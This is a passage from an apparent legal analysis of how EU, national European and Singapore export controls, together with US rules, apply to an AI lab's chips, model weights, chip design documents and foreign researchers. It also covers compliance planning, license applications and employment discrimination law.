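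Article 8 doesn't apply to residents of Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or the United States. It also exempts public information, basic scientific research and the minimum help needed to install, run or repair items that already have an export license.

*List of potential situations triggering (or not) controls on technical assistance*, by ESU Uliège, a research unit at the University of Liège in Belgium, covers six cases of laboratories that host researchers from outside the EU. In one, the visitor's project uses nothing listed in Annex I, but other projects in the same laboratory use listed items. ESU Uliège concludes that no license is needed in principle, provided the laboratory keeps the projects separate. In another, a visitor working on listed items in the EU helps her home laboratory by video call. ESU Uliège treats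 this help as technical assistance that needs a license or a notification.

ESU Uliège assumes in every case that someone already knows or has been told of a dangerous use. Even without that assumption, the video call could need a license if the visitor describes listed technology, because that is an ordinary export whatever the home laboratory plans to do with it.

### How far this resembles a deemed export

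Both US and EU rules can require a license for a conversation between people in the same room. The US rule depends on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the EU rule depends on where the visitor lives and whether the information is for a dangerous use.

The regulation refers to residents, although ESU Uliège write of "non-EU citizens", and a person may not live in their country of citizenship. If our four researchers were only visiting Paris, Article 8 would exempt the Chinese citizen if she lived in London, the Canadian if she lived in Toronto and the Indian citizen if she lived in California. It would apply only to the German citizen, if he had settled in Shanghai, even though he is an EU citizen.

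Permanent staff are an easier case because someone who moves to Paris for a three-year job is no longer a third-country resident on a temporary visit. Germany's *Foreign Trade and Payments Act* similarly counts people who live or habitually stay in Germany as residents. The EU regulation doesn't say how long a temporary stay can last, so an employer should ask the authority about a six-month intern if there is any sign of a military purpose.

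This approach is fairer to staff than a nationality test, and it targets the actual danger. But it works only if the employer or the authority knows about the danger, so a visitor who hides her plans can lawfully learn a great deal.

### Chips and quantum computers on the EU list

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) replaced Annex I in November 2025. Mondaq's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025) lists the new entries, including advanced chips in 3A501.a.16, quantum computers in 4A506 and several kinds of chip-making equipment in 3B501. ESU Uliège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) also mentions programmable logic devices, chips that a buyer can reconfigure after manufacture.

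According to *Check your material master* (2026), by the German customs software maker AEB, another update to the list took effect on 20 November 2026 and added more integrated circuits to 3A501. The update also added equipment for cleaning single wafers and for making chips with extreme-ultraviolet light.

The British entry with the same number was written to match the EU list and has a threshold of 6,000 TPP, so an H100 should fall well inside the EU entry. AEB's summary gives no figures, so an exporter of weaker chips would need to check the November text.

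Britain also has an entry for computers that contain these chips, but the only new computer entry in Mondaq's summary is for quantum computers. Even if the EU has no matching entry, exporting a server full of H100s may still be controlled. Under a general note to Annex I, exporters must not defeat the controls by shipping a listed component inside an unlisted product, if the component is the principal element and can feasibly be removed. Eight H100s make up most of a server's value, and a technician can remove them.

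The EU normally copies its dual-use control list, Annex I, from the lists of international groups. One of these, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus and has Russia as a member. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025) explains that Russia had blocked updates there, which led several EU member states to write national lists. The Commission can amend Annex I only in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of such groups. For the 2025 update, it relied on a notice of 23 May 2025, in which all the member states told it that they had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement".

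An exporter could argue that a commitment the group never adopted is not a Wassenaar commitment. The Commission can answer that the regulation covers commitments the member states accepted, even if the whole group did not agree to them. The Commission's reading seems better to us, since the exporter's would give Russia a veto over the EU's list. Either way, a lab has to follow the list unless a court annuls it.

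### Model weights and research

Annex I has no entry for model weights, and none of the additions that Mondaq and AEB describe covers them. The institute can normally send its own unpublished weights from Paris to any of its offices without an EU license, unless a catch-all control or sanctions apply. As in Britain, a specialized hacking model might fall under 4D004, and it is unclear whether weights count as software.

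Openly published weights are outside the list in either case, because its general notes exempt both software and technology in the public domain.

The EU's exemption for basic scientific research looks slightly wider than the British one. The EU text covers work done "principally" to gain new knowledge and not "primarily" aimed at a practical goal, while British guidance uses the word "solely". A study of why identical chips sometimes produce different results, with a secondary aim of fixing the problem, might qualify in Paris but not in London. National authorities apply the definition, so the institute should consult the relevant one before relying on the difference.

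### National lists

Under Article 9, a member state can control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. The lists of the three countries in our comparison reflect their industries, at least in part:

- France controls quantum computers, related technology, and equipment for designing, making and testing advanced electronic components.
- The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, controls advanced chip-making equipment.
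- Germany has a longer list, with entries for quantum computers, chips that work near absolute zero, etching machines, and technology for chips with gate-all-around transistors.

None of the three has reported a national entry for AI chips or model weights. But one German entry, 3D1907, could affect a lab that studies its own hardware. It covers software that reconstructs a chip's layout from electron-microscope images. An engineer might use such software to trace a fault. Most of the German entries for chip and quantum technology don't apply to exports to the partner countries, but this one has no such exception, so emailing the software from Munich to London may need a German license.

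A lab in Paris may need a license to export an item on Germany's national control list. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) notes that Article 10 lets member states require licenses for items on one another's lists. The French authority would first have to inform the lab that the item may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights.

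National lists can also shrink. Finland reported that the 2025 version of Annex I had replaced all but a few of the entries on its national list. The institute should therefore check Annex I first, then the list of the member state it exports from.

Germany has a further power that comes closer to the US order of June 2026. Under section 6 of its Foreign Trade and Payments Act, the government can restrict a particular transaction or action to avert a danger to essential security interests or foreign relations. The power doesn't depend on the item being on a control list or having a weapons use. It is doubtful that the government could use it to stop a Munich lab from showing a model to its own foreign staff, because the Act is about foreign trade and those staff live in Germany.

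### National rules on technical assistance

A member state can extend Article 8 to unlisted items, such as most model weights. France and Germany haven't reported doing so. But Germany's *Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance* has separate rules on technical support, so a Munich lab has to check those as well. The Dutch Strategic Services Act bans technical assistance related to WMD instead of requiring a license.

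Ireland, Croatia, Italy, Hungary, Sweden and the Flemish part of Belgium have extended the rule both to unlisted items and to cases of mere suspicion. An institute in Dublin would have to notify the authority if it suspected that a visitor's chips were for a missile program, whereas one in Paris would have to do so only if it knew.

A Munich lab is subject to German penalties. An individual who breaks export rules through negligence can be fined up to €500,000, and a company can be fined up to €40 million for offenses by its senior staff. An attempt can also be punishable.

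### Screening foreign researchers

Governments increasingly check researchers for "knowledge security", which means keeping sensitive knowledge from foreign states that might misuse it. These checks are separate from export licensing, and the EU has not harmonized them.

France can designate all or part of a sensitive laboratory as a restricted zone. Anyone who wants to work there needs permission, which follows a government security review. The rule covers French citizens as well as foreigners, so the German and Chinese researchers would go through the same procedure, although the outcome might differ. An institute outside such a zone has no equivalent step, but it should ask early whether a French partner's laboratory is in one, because a review can delay a joint project.

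Germany doesn't appear to have a general permit for foreign researchers. The authorities can run security checks on visa applicants, but research organizations do most of the screening. BAFA's *Export Control and Academia Manual* says that export law can affect work with visiting scientists but is far from covering all research. BAFA also warns that its advice doesn't bind prosecutors or courts.

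The Dutch government plans to go further. In 2025 it published a draft law that would require a government check on people before they work with certain sensitive knowledge. The draft does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. For now, Dutch institutions do their own checks and can ask a national contact point for advice. A lab that plans to open in Amsterdam in 2027 should check the bill again before making job offers, including whether it covers private or international institutes as well as universities.

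In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that a ban on Iranian citizens at certain nuclear sites and courses was discriminatory. Any employer in the EU that simply copied a US list of countries into its hiring policy would have a problem under equal-treatment law.

The Commission's 2021 recommendation on compliance programs for research organizations applies in all three countries. It isn't binding, but it suggests what an authority is likely to expect. Management should name someone responsible for export control, train staff, screen projects and partners before work begins, keep records, and secure controlled files. For our institute, this means asking where a visitor lives, who employs them and what they will work on.

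| | France | Germany | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| National list | Quantum technology and equipment for advanced electronics, among others | Quantum and chip technology, among others | Advanced chip-making equipment, among others |
| Technical assistance with unlisted items | No extension of Article 8 | No extension of Article 8, but separate national rules | Ban on help for WMD |
| License for items passing through another member state | No | Yes, under certain conditions | In individual cases |
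| Screening of researchers | Permission to work in restricted zones | Visa checks and employers' own screening | Employers' own screening, with a bill pending |

### Sharing files with London and Singapore

Suppose staff in Paris and Munich keep the chip design document in a shared folder. Under EU law they need no license until they give access to someone outside the EU. (A colleague in Belfast should not count as outside, because Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.)

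If the EU office gives a colleague in London access to a controlled document, it is exporting that document. It can probably use EU001, a general license that covers most of Annex I and the same partner countries as the exemption in Article 8. The office doesn't have to apply for EU001, but it must notify its national authority or register, and it can't use the license if it knows of a weapons use.

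EU001 doesn't cover Singapore. Another general license, EU007, lets a company send most listed software and technology to its subsidiaries and sister companies in sixteen countries, including Singapore. It looks ideal for a multinational lab, but our institute would struggle to meet the conditions:

- The exporter must wholly own the Singapore company, or the same parent must directly and wholly own both.
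- The direct parent and the organization with ultimate control must be in the EU or a partner country. An institute headquartered in Geneva passes this test, and one headquartered in Singapore fails.
- Both companies must use the technology only for commercial product development.
- The Singapore company must return and delete the technology when the development work ends.

The third condition is the hardest for a research institute to meet, because tracing a fault for a scientific paper isn't commercial product development. The first condition may also fail if the Singapore office is a branch rather than a separate company. The drafters seem to have had product companies in mind, so a chip maker can share more easily with its Singapore engineers than a nonprofit lab can.

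The institute should therefore expect to apply for an individual or global license before it opens the folder to Singapore. Germany has a national general license, No. 44, for certain electronic exports, and the Munich office should check whether it covers this transfer. Even with an EU license, the institute would need US permission to send this document to Singapore.

A simpler solution is to keep the chip document in a folder that only the EU offices can open and share the findings once they are published. As in Britain, sending an unpublished draft abroad could require a license if it contains controlled technology.

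### The four researchers in Paris

We assume that all four people live in France and work on the permanent staff, outside any restricted zone, and that the work involves no sanctions or weapons use. Under EU and French export law, none of the sixteen pairs of person and task needs a license while the work stays in Paris. The answers would be the same in Munich or Amsterdam. Because nationality makes no difference here, the table shows what happens when the material moves.

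| Task | Stays in Paris or goes to Munich | Paris shares it with London | Paris shares it with Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying a closed model | No license | No license for ordinary questions and answers | No license for ordinary questions and answers |
| Studying its raw weights | No license | Normally no license, as weights have no entry | Normally no license, as weights have no entry |
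| Studying open weights | No license | No license: public domain | No license: public domain |
| Using chip design information | No license | License, probably the general license EU001 | License, probably individual or global |

US law adds the same conditions as in London, including those on the Chinese citizen's access to the chip document.

The two systems differ most for the Canadian researcher's hypothetical brother, who has only Iranian citizenship. The European Union's Iran sanctions now restrict most of the goods and technology on Annex I, but they apply to people who are in Iran or live there. He lives in Paris, so EU law should let him read the chip document at his desk. Under US anti-terrorism controls, the institute would still need a US license or a safe harbor before showing him the document.

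## A site in Singapore

At a Singapore office, local export law would let all four researchers do all four tasks, but the institute would need a US license to bring in its 2,000 chips. The local rules are in the *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002*, which took effect on 1 January 2003. Singapore Customs administers the Act and grants export licenses, which Singapore calls permits.

### What needs a permit

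Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview* lists the activities the Act controls. Export means taking goods out of Singapore. Transshipment means unloading goods that are passing through and reloading them onto the same or another ship or plane, while goods in transit stay on board. An intangible transfer is the electronic equivalent of an export. Brokering means arranging a contract that is likely to move controlled items from one foreign country to another.

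The Act does not control imports, so the institute needs no permit under it to bring its chips into Singapore. It may need one to ship them out again, for instance if it closes the office and moves the cluster to London.

Customs requires brokers to register only for certain categories of items. *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls* (2024), a set of Customs slides, appears to limit these to five military categories. If so, a manager in Singapore who arranges for servers to go from Malaysia to Paris needn't register, unless the deal is linked to weapons of mass destruction (WMD).

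Exporters should apply for a permit at least five working days before loading the goods, according to the Customs guide *Strategic Goods Control Scope of Control*. That is shorter than the 90-day limit in the US process, but it is a filing deadline and doesn't guarantee a decision within five days. Singapore Customs' *Permit and Registration Requirements Overview* also mentions bulk permits, which may suit a lab that expects to export controlled files regularly.

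Singapore Customs warns companies not to assume that another country's license exemption applies there. Even if a chip maker needs no US license to send a document to France, its Singapore office could still need a permit to send it. Breaching a permit's conditions can bring a fine of up to S$50,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both.

### Sharing technology with colleagues

Customs defines an intangible transfer as transmitting controlled technology electronically in Singapore, or making it available on a computer there so that a person in a foreign country can access it. The definition does not mention nationality. If a colleague hands the Chinese citizen a printed chip design in the Singapore office, or explains it at a whiteboard, the institute does not need a permit because neither act meets the definition. But the institute may need one if it lets a Singaporean employee open the file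 from a hotel in Tokyo.

Read literally, the first half of the definition could cover an email between two desks in the same office. Customs groups intangible transfers with exports, which suggests that this part of the definition covers only transmissions out of the country. The institute should still ask Customs to confirm this before it circulates a controlled file by email.

A video call also counts if someone shares controlled technology on it. As in Britain and the EU, giving London staff access to a folder in Singapore could require a permit even if none of them opens it.

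Keeping the document on a London server avoids part of the problem, because Singapore staff who read it on that server are not making anything available from Singapore. But the London office is then exporting the document under British law, and a reply from Singapore that quotes it would be a transfer out of Singapore.

### The catch-all for weapons of mass destruction

The Act also covers unlisted goods and technology that are intended or likely to be used for WMD. According to the Customs slides, this catch-all applies to anyone who knows or suspects such a use, or has been notified of one by the authorities. If the institute suspects that a foreign partner wants its unpublished protein-design model for a weapons program, it needs a permit before it sends the weights, even though weights are not on any list.

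This catch-all is narrower than the European ones in two ways. It covers only WMD and the missiles that deliver them, whereas the EU's also covers military uses in countries under an arms embargo. It also seems to apply only to activities the Act regulates. Britain can require a license for teaching a weapons engineer in a London classroom, but giving the same lesson in person in Singapore doesn't seem to be an export or an intangible transfer. Other laws might still forbid it.

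Separate trade regulations ban all commercial trade in goods with North Korea and restrict trade in weapons-related goods with several other countries, including Iran. These rules depend on where goods come from or go, and they do not stop a researcher born in Iran from reading a file in Singapore.

### Does the list cover AI chips?

The Strategic Goods (Control) Order 2025, which took effect on 1 December 2025, lists the items that need a permit. Singapore bases this list largely on those of other bodies. The Customs slides show that the previous Order, from 2024, drew on the 2023 munitions list of the Wassenaar Arrangement and a 2023 EU list. Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions SGCO2025* describes the EU's dual-use list as an amalgamation of the lists of four international groups.

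If the 2025 Order has the same time lag, it follows the EU list of 2024. The EU added its entry for AI chips only in November 2025, so Singapore's list might not cover an H100 under that entry. Singapore may also have left the entry out because the EU adopted it after Russia had blocked updates at Wassenaar. But Singapore's Order came into force a few weeks after the EU's change, so the drafters could have included it. The institute can settle this by looking for 3A501.a.16 in the Order.

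Even without that entry, the institute shouldn't assume its hardware and chip documents are uncontrolled. The EU list has long covered high-performance computers, and a server with eight H100s may be powerful enough to be included. Another old entry, 3E002, covers technology for developing or producing certain advanced processor cores. The H100's design documents may well fall under it, so the safe course is to get a permit before sending them abroad.

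Model weights are simpler, because the EU list has no entry for them and Singapore is unlikely to have added one to its own. The Singapore office can normally send its own weights to Paris without a permit.

### Singapore's position on other countries' controls

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, as Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated on 17 November 2026. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that he also promised "clear and firm" action against businesses that use Singapore to get around those controls or that break its own laws.

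A minister explained in February 2025 how these two seemingly conflicting statements are consistent, in remarks that AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) quotes. The minister said the government will investigate and act under Singapore law if a company in Singapore uses deceptive or dishonest practices to evade export controls that it is subject to. So shipping a chip without a US license is not in itself a crime in Singapore, but lying to the supplier to get the chip can be.

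The approach leaves a gap when a company's plans change after the sale. Suppose a company truthfully tells Dell that it will use some servers itself, then a year later sends them to a buyer in China. It may have broken US law, but it did not lie when it bought the servers. Unless the servers are on Singapore's own control list or the company made a false customs declaration, Singapore's prosecutors might have little to charge it with.

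Customs has also issued a circular on advanced semiconductors and AI. According to Chambers' *Singapore Customs Circular Highlights Compliance Expectations for Advanced Semiconductors and AI Technologies*, companies should seek legal advice where appropriate on deals subject to foreign export controls. US law matters to the institute in Singapore mainly because its suppliers must obey it and BIS can penalize the institute directly.

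### The server prosecution

Singapore is testing its approach in a criminal case over servers believed to contain Nvidia chips. An anonymous tip-off, which the home affairs minister said had not come from any country, started the case. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that the servers went from US suppliers to companies in Singapore and on to Malaysia, and that the authorities thought the servers most likely contained items under US export controls.

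The main charges concern the Aperia Group, a set of Singapore technology companies. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 three of its executives conspired to falsely tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. A man linked to another company, Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Super Micro that he worked for Luxuriate and that Luxuriate would keep the servers and lease them out.

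Prosecutors charged a fourth person in April 2026, and in July they added four companies to the case, along with money laundering charges. Police blocked the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Berita Harian's *Jual cip Nvidia* (2026) reports that one man is accused of spending more than 137 million ringgit in criminal proceeds on a luxury bungalow.

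On 13 November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, an officer of two companies that had allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports that he is accused of consenting to money laundering by those companies. Each charge carries up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to S$500,000. The charges brought the total in the case to five people and six companies.

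No court appears to have reached a verdict. The first four defendants had not entered pleas as of 1 July, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud and money laundering charges* (2026).

None of the reported charges is for breaking US export law or the Strategic Goods (Control) Act. To prove fraud, prosecutors need to show that the defendants deceived the suppliers, whether or not the United States was right to control the chips. The end-user form a lab signs for a chip maker can therefore have criminal consequences in Singapore. If the institute states that it alone will use the servers but already plans to hand half of them to a partner, it risks a fraud charge even if both organizations are respectable.

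Singapore has had less success with Megaspeed, the data-center company behind much of the US concern. Police investigated possible false declarations in its server purchases but found insufficient evidence of offenses. They gave a former executive a stern warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports both the allegations that Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms and the company's denial of wrongdoing.

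### Singapore's response to the November rule

After the United States announced its license requirement on 16 November, two Singapore ministries said they were studying the details and talking to affected companies and US officials (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). Digital minister Josephine Teo asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, 2026).

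Wong offered to help US officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips. There is a precedent in BIS's on-site inspection of Megaspeed's goods and documents in June 2025. Wong also argued that most chips sold to Singapore never arrive there. Tham cites 2025 figures in which Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's chip revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there.

The gap has an innocent explanation, since multinationals often pay through a regional office for equipment they install elsewhere. This practice also makes diversion harder to spot, because an invoice from Singapore doesn't show where the chips ended up. The new requirement is only loosely targeted at this problem. US law generally treats goods that only pass through a country as exports to their final destination, so chips bound for Australia via Singapore should not need the Singapore license. The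 1 percent that stays in Singapore does need one, unless the buyer qualifies for the exclusion for US companies. Wong said that Singapore could manage the effect on transshipment and was more concerned about the chips used locally.

On 17 November Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for continued access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). The meeting does not appear to have led to an exemption for Singapore by early December. Singapore has a strong reason to cooperate, because BIS warned in the rule that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status under US export controls.

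### Two labs in Singapore

A Singapore branch of a lab headquartered in Boston can receive 2,000 H100-class chips without a US license, provided the exporter files the required reports. The exclusion probably also covers the chip documents, because Morrison Foerster describes both the license requirement and the exclusion as applying to more than the chips. But BIS's summary mentions only semiconductors, so the branch should check the regulation before it opens a design file.

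If the Boston lab is a university or a charity, it should also ask BIS whether it counts as a "company". The exclusion depends on who receives the chips. If the branch later gives 200 of them to a Singaporean university, that transfer within the country needs a license.

The independent institute needs a license for the same 2,000 chips, whether its headquarters is in Geneva or Singapore. It should also check whether it needs a license for each replacement chip. Its main alternative is still to rent computing time from a US cloud company.

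If a US university and a Singaporean university each own half of a joint venture lab headquartered in Singapore, it is hard to say that the lab has a US parent. The lab should expect to need a license unless BIS tells it otherwise.

All of these labs face the same US limit on how much computing power they can supply to Chinese companies.

### The four researchers in Singapore

The table assumes that all four are permanent staff, that the work stays in Singapore, and that nobody has a WMD purpose or appears on a restricted-party list. It treats closed weights as EAR99.

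| Task or item | Singapore law | US law: branch of a US lab | US law: independent institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying a closed model, all four | No permit for ordinary questions | No license | No license |
| Studying its raw weights, all four | No permit | No license | No license |
| Studying open weights, all four | No permit | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |
| Chip design information: German, Canadian and Indian citizens | No permit | Probably no license | The institute needs a license or exception to receive it, and a condition could exclude someone |
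| Chip design information: Chinese citizen | No permit | Probably no license if the deemed-reexport exemption still stands | Same as for her colleagues, if that exemption still stands |
| Bringing in 2,000 H100-class chips | No permit to import | No license, but the exporter must file reports | License |

Whether the US requires a license for hardware can have little to do with who uses it. The Boston lab could staff its Singapore branch entirely with Chinese citizens and let them use all 2,000 chips without a license, but a Singaporean institute that employed only Singaporeans would need a license to buy one chip.

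The chip document is again the difficulty for the Canadian researcher's hypothetical brother, who has only Iranian citizenship. Singapore law would let him read it in the office, but as in London and Paris, either lab would need a US license or a safe harbor before sharing it with him.

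## Organizing access, licenses and exceptions inside the lab

A person's permission to open a file depends on facts that can change, such as their citizenship, their employer or a new government order. A lab with 300 staff can't call its lawyers each time someone needs a file. Organizations that handle controlled technology therefore write a technology control plan, with procedures that set out who may use what and under which conditions. Defense contractors, chip makers and universities have used such plans for decades.

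In its older guidance, BIS lists six elements it looks for in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

A plan matters even when nobody needs a license. Under the deemed-export exemption for advanced chips, a Chinese engineer in California may read a design without a license but may not send it to China, and her employer's controls are the main safeguard against that. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) found that BIS relied partly on these controls but had no program to assess whether they worked. The inspector general took no position on the exemption but recommended that BIS act to reduce the risk. BIS agreed and planned more outreach to companies. A lab probably won't hear from BIS that its plan is weak until something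 has gone wrong.

### Building the plan

The institute starts with an inventory of its weights, code, chip documents and servers. The originals are easy to list, but copies of a chip document may also sit in email attachments, laptop backups or the search index of an AI assistant. For each item, the institute records the ECCN, every reason for control, any limits in the supplier's contract and the date of the last check. New files from a chip maker should stay locked until someone has classified them. That person needs a deadline of a few days, or researchers will start getting around the lock by sending each other screenshots.

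The institute then sorts the material into access groups. Four are probably enough:

- published material, open to everyone;
- ordinary internal files and closed weights classified as EAR99, open to staff who need them;
- listed technology, such as chip designs, open to people who need it and have passed an export check;
- anything under a government order or a license condition, open only to named people.

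We would define the groups by the material they give access to and never create one for "Chinese staff". Nationality matters only in the export check for the last two groups, and the result of that check can change when the law changes. In London, Paris and Singapore, the system should also block access to listed technology when an account logs in from another country, because local law depends mainly on whether the file leaves the country.

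For stored files, a log of who opened what is usually enough. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argue in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) that AI models need more, because an unreleased model can produce controlled information on demand, for instance when a researcher tests whether it can help design a weapon. They recommend logging what people ask and what the model answers. The log will contain any controlled information the model produced, so it needs the same access limits as a chip design. In Europe, privacy law also restricts how closely an employer can monitor its staff.

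Before a visit, the host should record who employs and pays the visitor, where they live and what they will see. Guest accounts should give access only to published material by default. If the visit includes controlled technology, the lab also needs to know the visitor's most recent citizenship or permanent residence.

Staff who travel should take a laptop without controlled files. Remote work is easier to overlook because an employee who moves from Paris to Singapore for family reasons may tell HR but not the people who manage access.

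#### When an order arrives

After the June 2026 letter, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to map their use of frontier models, including indirect use by staff and contractors. Adapted to our institute, a procedure could look like this:

1. An officer on duty, with a deputy in another time zone, has the authority to shut off a model without a meeting.
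2. The officer blocks the model everywhere, using a current list of the programs that call it. The list includes alternative names for the model and any rules that switch to it automatically.
3. The institute locks its own copies of the weights and asks its cloud providers whether they still route requests to the model.
4. Staff record when access stopped and which model replaced it.
5. Lawyers work out who can have access again. Project leaders check that the replacement suits their experiments and meets their contracts.

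Blocking everyone's access for a night does little harm compared with an unlicensed export. The institute should rehearse the procedure at least once a year, on a weekend.

### Three ways to let a restricted person contribute

If a new US control barred the Chinese researcher in California from the raw weights of a closed model, the institute would have three ways to keep her on the project.

The institute can publish the weights if it owns them and the export control doesn't cover publication. This gives the researcher everything her colleagues have, but it also gives everyone else permanent access. A company that lends the institute its weights will almost certainly refuse to let them be published. A less drastic alternative is to train and publish a small model that shows the same behavior.

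The institute can also keep the weights where she can't read them and let her use the model through an interface. She can study the model's behavior through a chat window, but she needs to see its internal computations to explain that behavior. A richer interface could run her code on the model and return selected measurements, such as the numbers it computes while processing a sentence. She could do much of her work that way, though each new kind of measurement might need approval, and she would lose the chance to find something unexpected by exploring freely.

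Whether this route works depends on how the government words the control. If it restricts only the weights, an interface should work, as long as the measurements don't let her rebuild a large part of the weights. If it restricts access, as Commerce tried to do in June, an interface doesn't help. Khawam and Schnabel have also argued that a model's output can itself be controlled technology, so individual answers can be a problem too.

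A license is the only route that gives her the raw weights while keeping them secret.

| Route | What she can study | Main cost | Main legal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Everything, if the weights themselves are published | The institute can't take the weights back | Whether the control covers publication |
| Interface | Behavior, and internals if the interface returns measurements | Slower and less open-ended research | Whether access or an answer counts as an export |
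| License | Whatever the license allows | Months of waiting, then reporting duties | Whether BIS will refuse, add conditions or later revoke it |

We would set up the interface first and apply for a license at the same time if the project needs the raw weights for a year or more.

The lab normally can't publish chip documents because they belong to the chip maker. A colleague with access could trace the fault and give an engineer without access only the result, such as "don't use this instruction". The colleague has to explain it carefully, since describing the circuit would release the technology that the engineer isn't allowed to receive.

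### Applying for a license

The Canadian researcher's hypothetical brother, who has only Iranian citizenship, is a clearer case. He needs a license to read the chip document in California, and the institute applies for it through BIS's online system.

BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) allow only one foreign person per application. The institute has to supply:

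- copies of his passport, visa and work authorization, all of them valid;
- a letter that identifies the technology by ECCN and explains where he will receive it, in what form, and what he will do with it;
- a resume;
- the institute's technology control plan.

"For research purposes" is too vague a description of the use. The letter should give specifics, for example that he will use three named documents to find out why certain chips return wrong results. It also has to cover what the institute hopes to gain from his work and whether comparable technology is available abroad.

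The resume is more intrusive than an ordinary one. It includes his place of birth, every citizenship and permanent residence, each job and the skills he learned there, his publications and any military service, and the institute must explain any gaps. His latest citizenship determines whether he needs a license, but BIS considers much more of his background when deciding whether to grant it.

Because BIS wants a valid visa and work authorization, the institute may be unable to apply for a license until a new employee is nearly ready to start. The employee could then spend the first months of a two-year contract waiting for it.

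A licensing officer checks that the application is complete, that the ECCN is right, that the stated use makes sense and whether the foreign national is barred from receiving the item. The officer also considers any advice from BIS's enforcement staff and consults the Defense, Energy and State Departments. A more senior officer then reviews the decision. BIS's policy is to approve if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the applicant accepts the conditions, but it also considers its licensing policy for the technology.

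#### How long it takes

BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average processing time of 62 days for about 30,500 applications of all kinds in 2025. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) compares this with 38 days in 2023 and calls the increase stark. BIS points out that the average was already 60 days in 2024 and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work in 2025.

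Technology companies report much longer waits. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* (2026), a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56 percent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days. The median was 210 days for companies that listed China as a main market, compared with 135 for the others. Some respondents complained of particularly long delays for deemed exports.

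The survey had only 31 substantive responses, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. But the official average leaves out pending applications, so one that has waited a year doesn't raise the average until BIS decides it. For a deemed export of chip technology, we would plan for six months or more. In April 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, would direct BIS to decide within 90 days. The regulations already set a 90-day limit, so the bill's reporting and audit requirements might make more difference.

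#### After approval

The brother must confirm in writing that he understands the license and will get any permission he needs before passing on the technology. The license lasts only as long as his visa and work authorization. Each year the institute reports whether his immigration status or job has changed. BIS notes that employers often report "no change" when a document has expired. If he becomes a US permanent resident, he no longer needs the license. If he moves to the London office, he may need a new one.

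### Discrimination law

It is usually illegal for an employer to hire only US citizens to avoid this paperwork. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that export rules contain no hiring requirements and don't justify limiting a job to citizens, since permanent residents and refugees need no export license either.

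The lab has to know a person's citizenship or immigration status to apply the deemed-export rule, but asking everyone for proof can be discriminatory. The Justice Department advises employers to check only people whose jobs involve controlled items, to explain why they are asking, and to keep the check separate from Form I-9, which employers use to verify that a new employee may work in the United States. Employees choose which of the accepted documents to show for that form.

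General Motors made the mistake of combining the two checks and requiring permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. According to the Justice Department, the company agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 in civil penalties, train staff and change its procedures. At our institute, the same mistake would have affected the Indian permanent resident, who needs no export license.

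The Justice Department still looks for such cases. Its *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* includes a March 2026 letter to a Miami manufacturing and distribution company that had described too narrowly who counts as a US person.

A lab can also face discrimination claims for favoring foreign workers. In August 2026, OpenAI and a subsidiary agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle claims that they had discouraged US workers from applying for jobs meant for people on temporary visas. The Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers* notes that fewer than ten positions were at issue. The case did not involve export controls, but it shows how closely the department is watching AI labs.

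The institute's options are less clear when a Chinese applicant on a temporary visa would need a license. The immigration statute's ban on citizenship discrimination in hiring mainly protects citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, but other laws still protect her from discrimination by race or national origin. The safest approach is to choose the best candidate first, then work out what access that person needs and whether the institute can get it.

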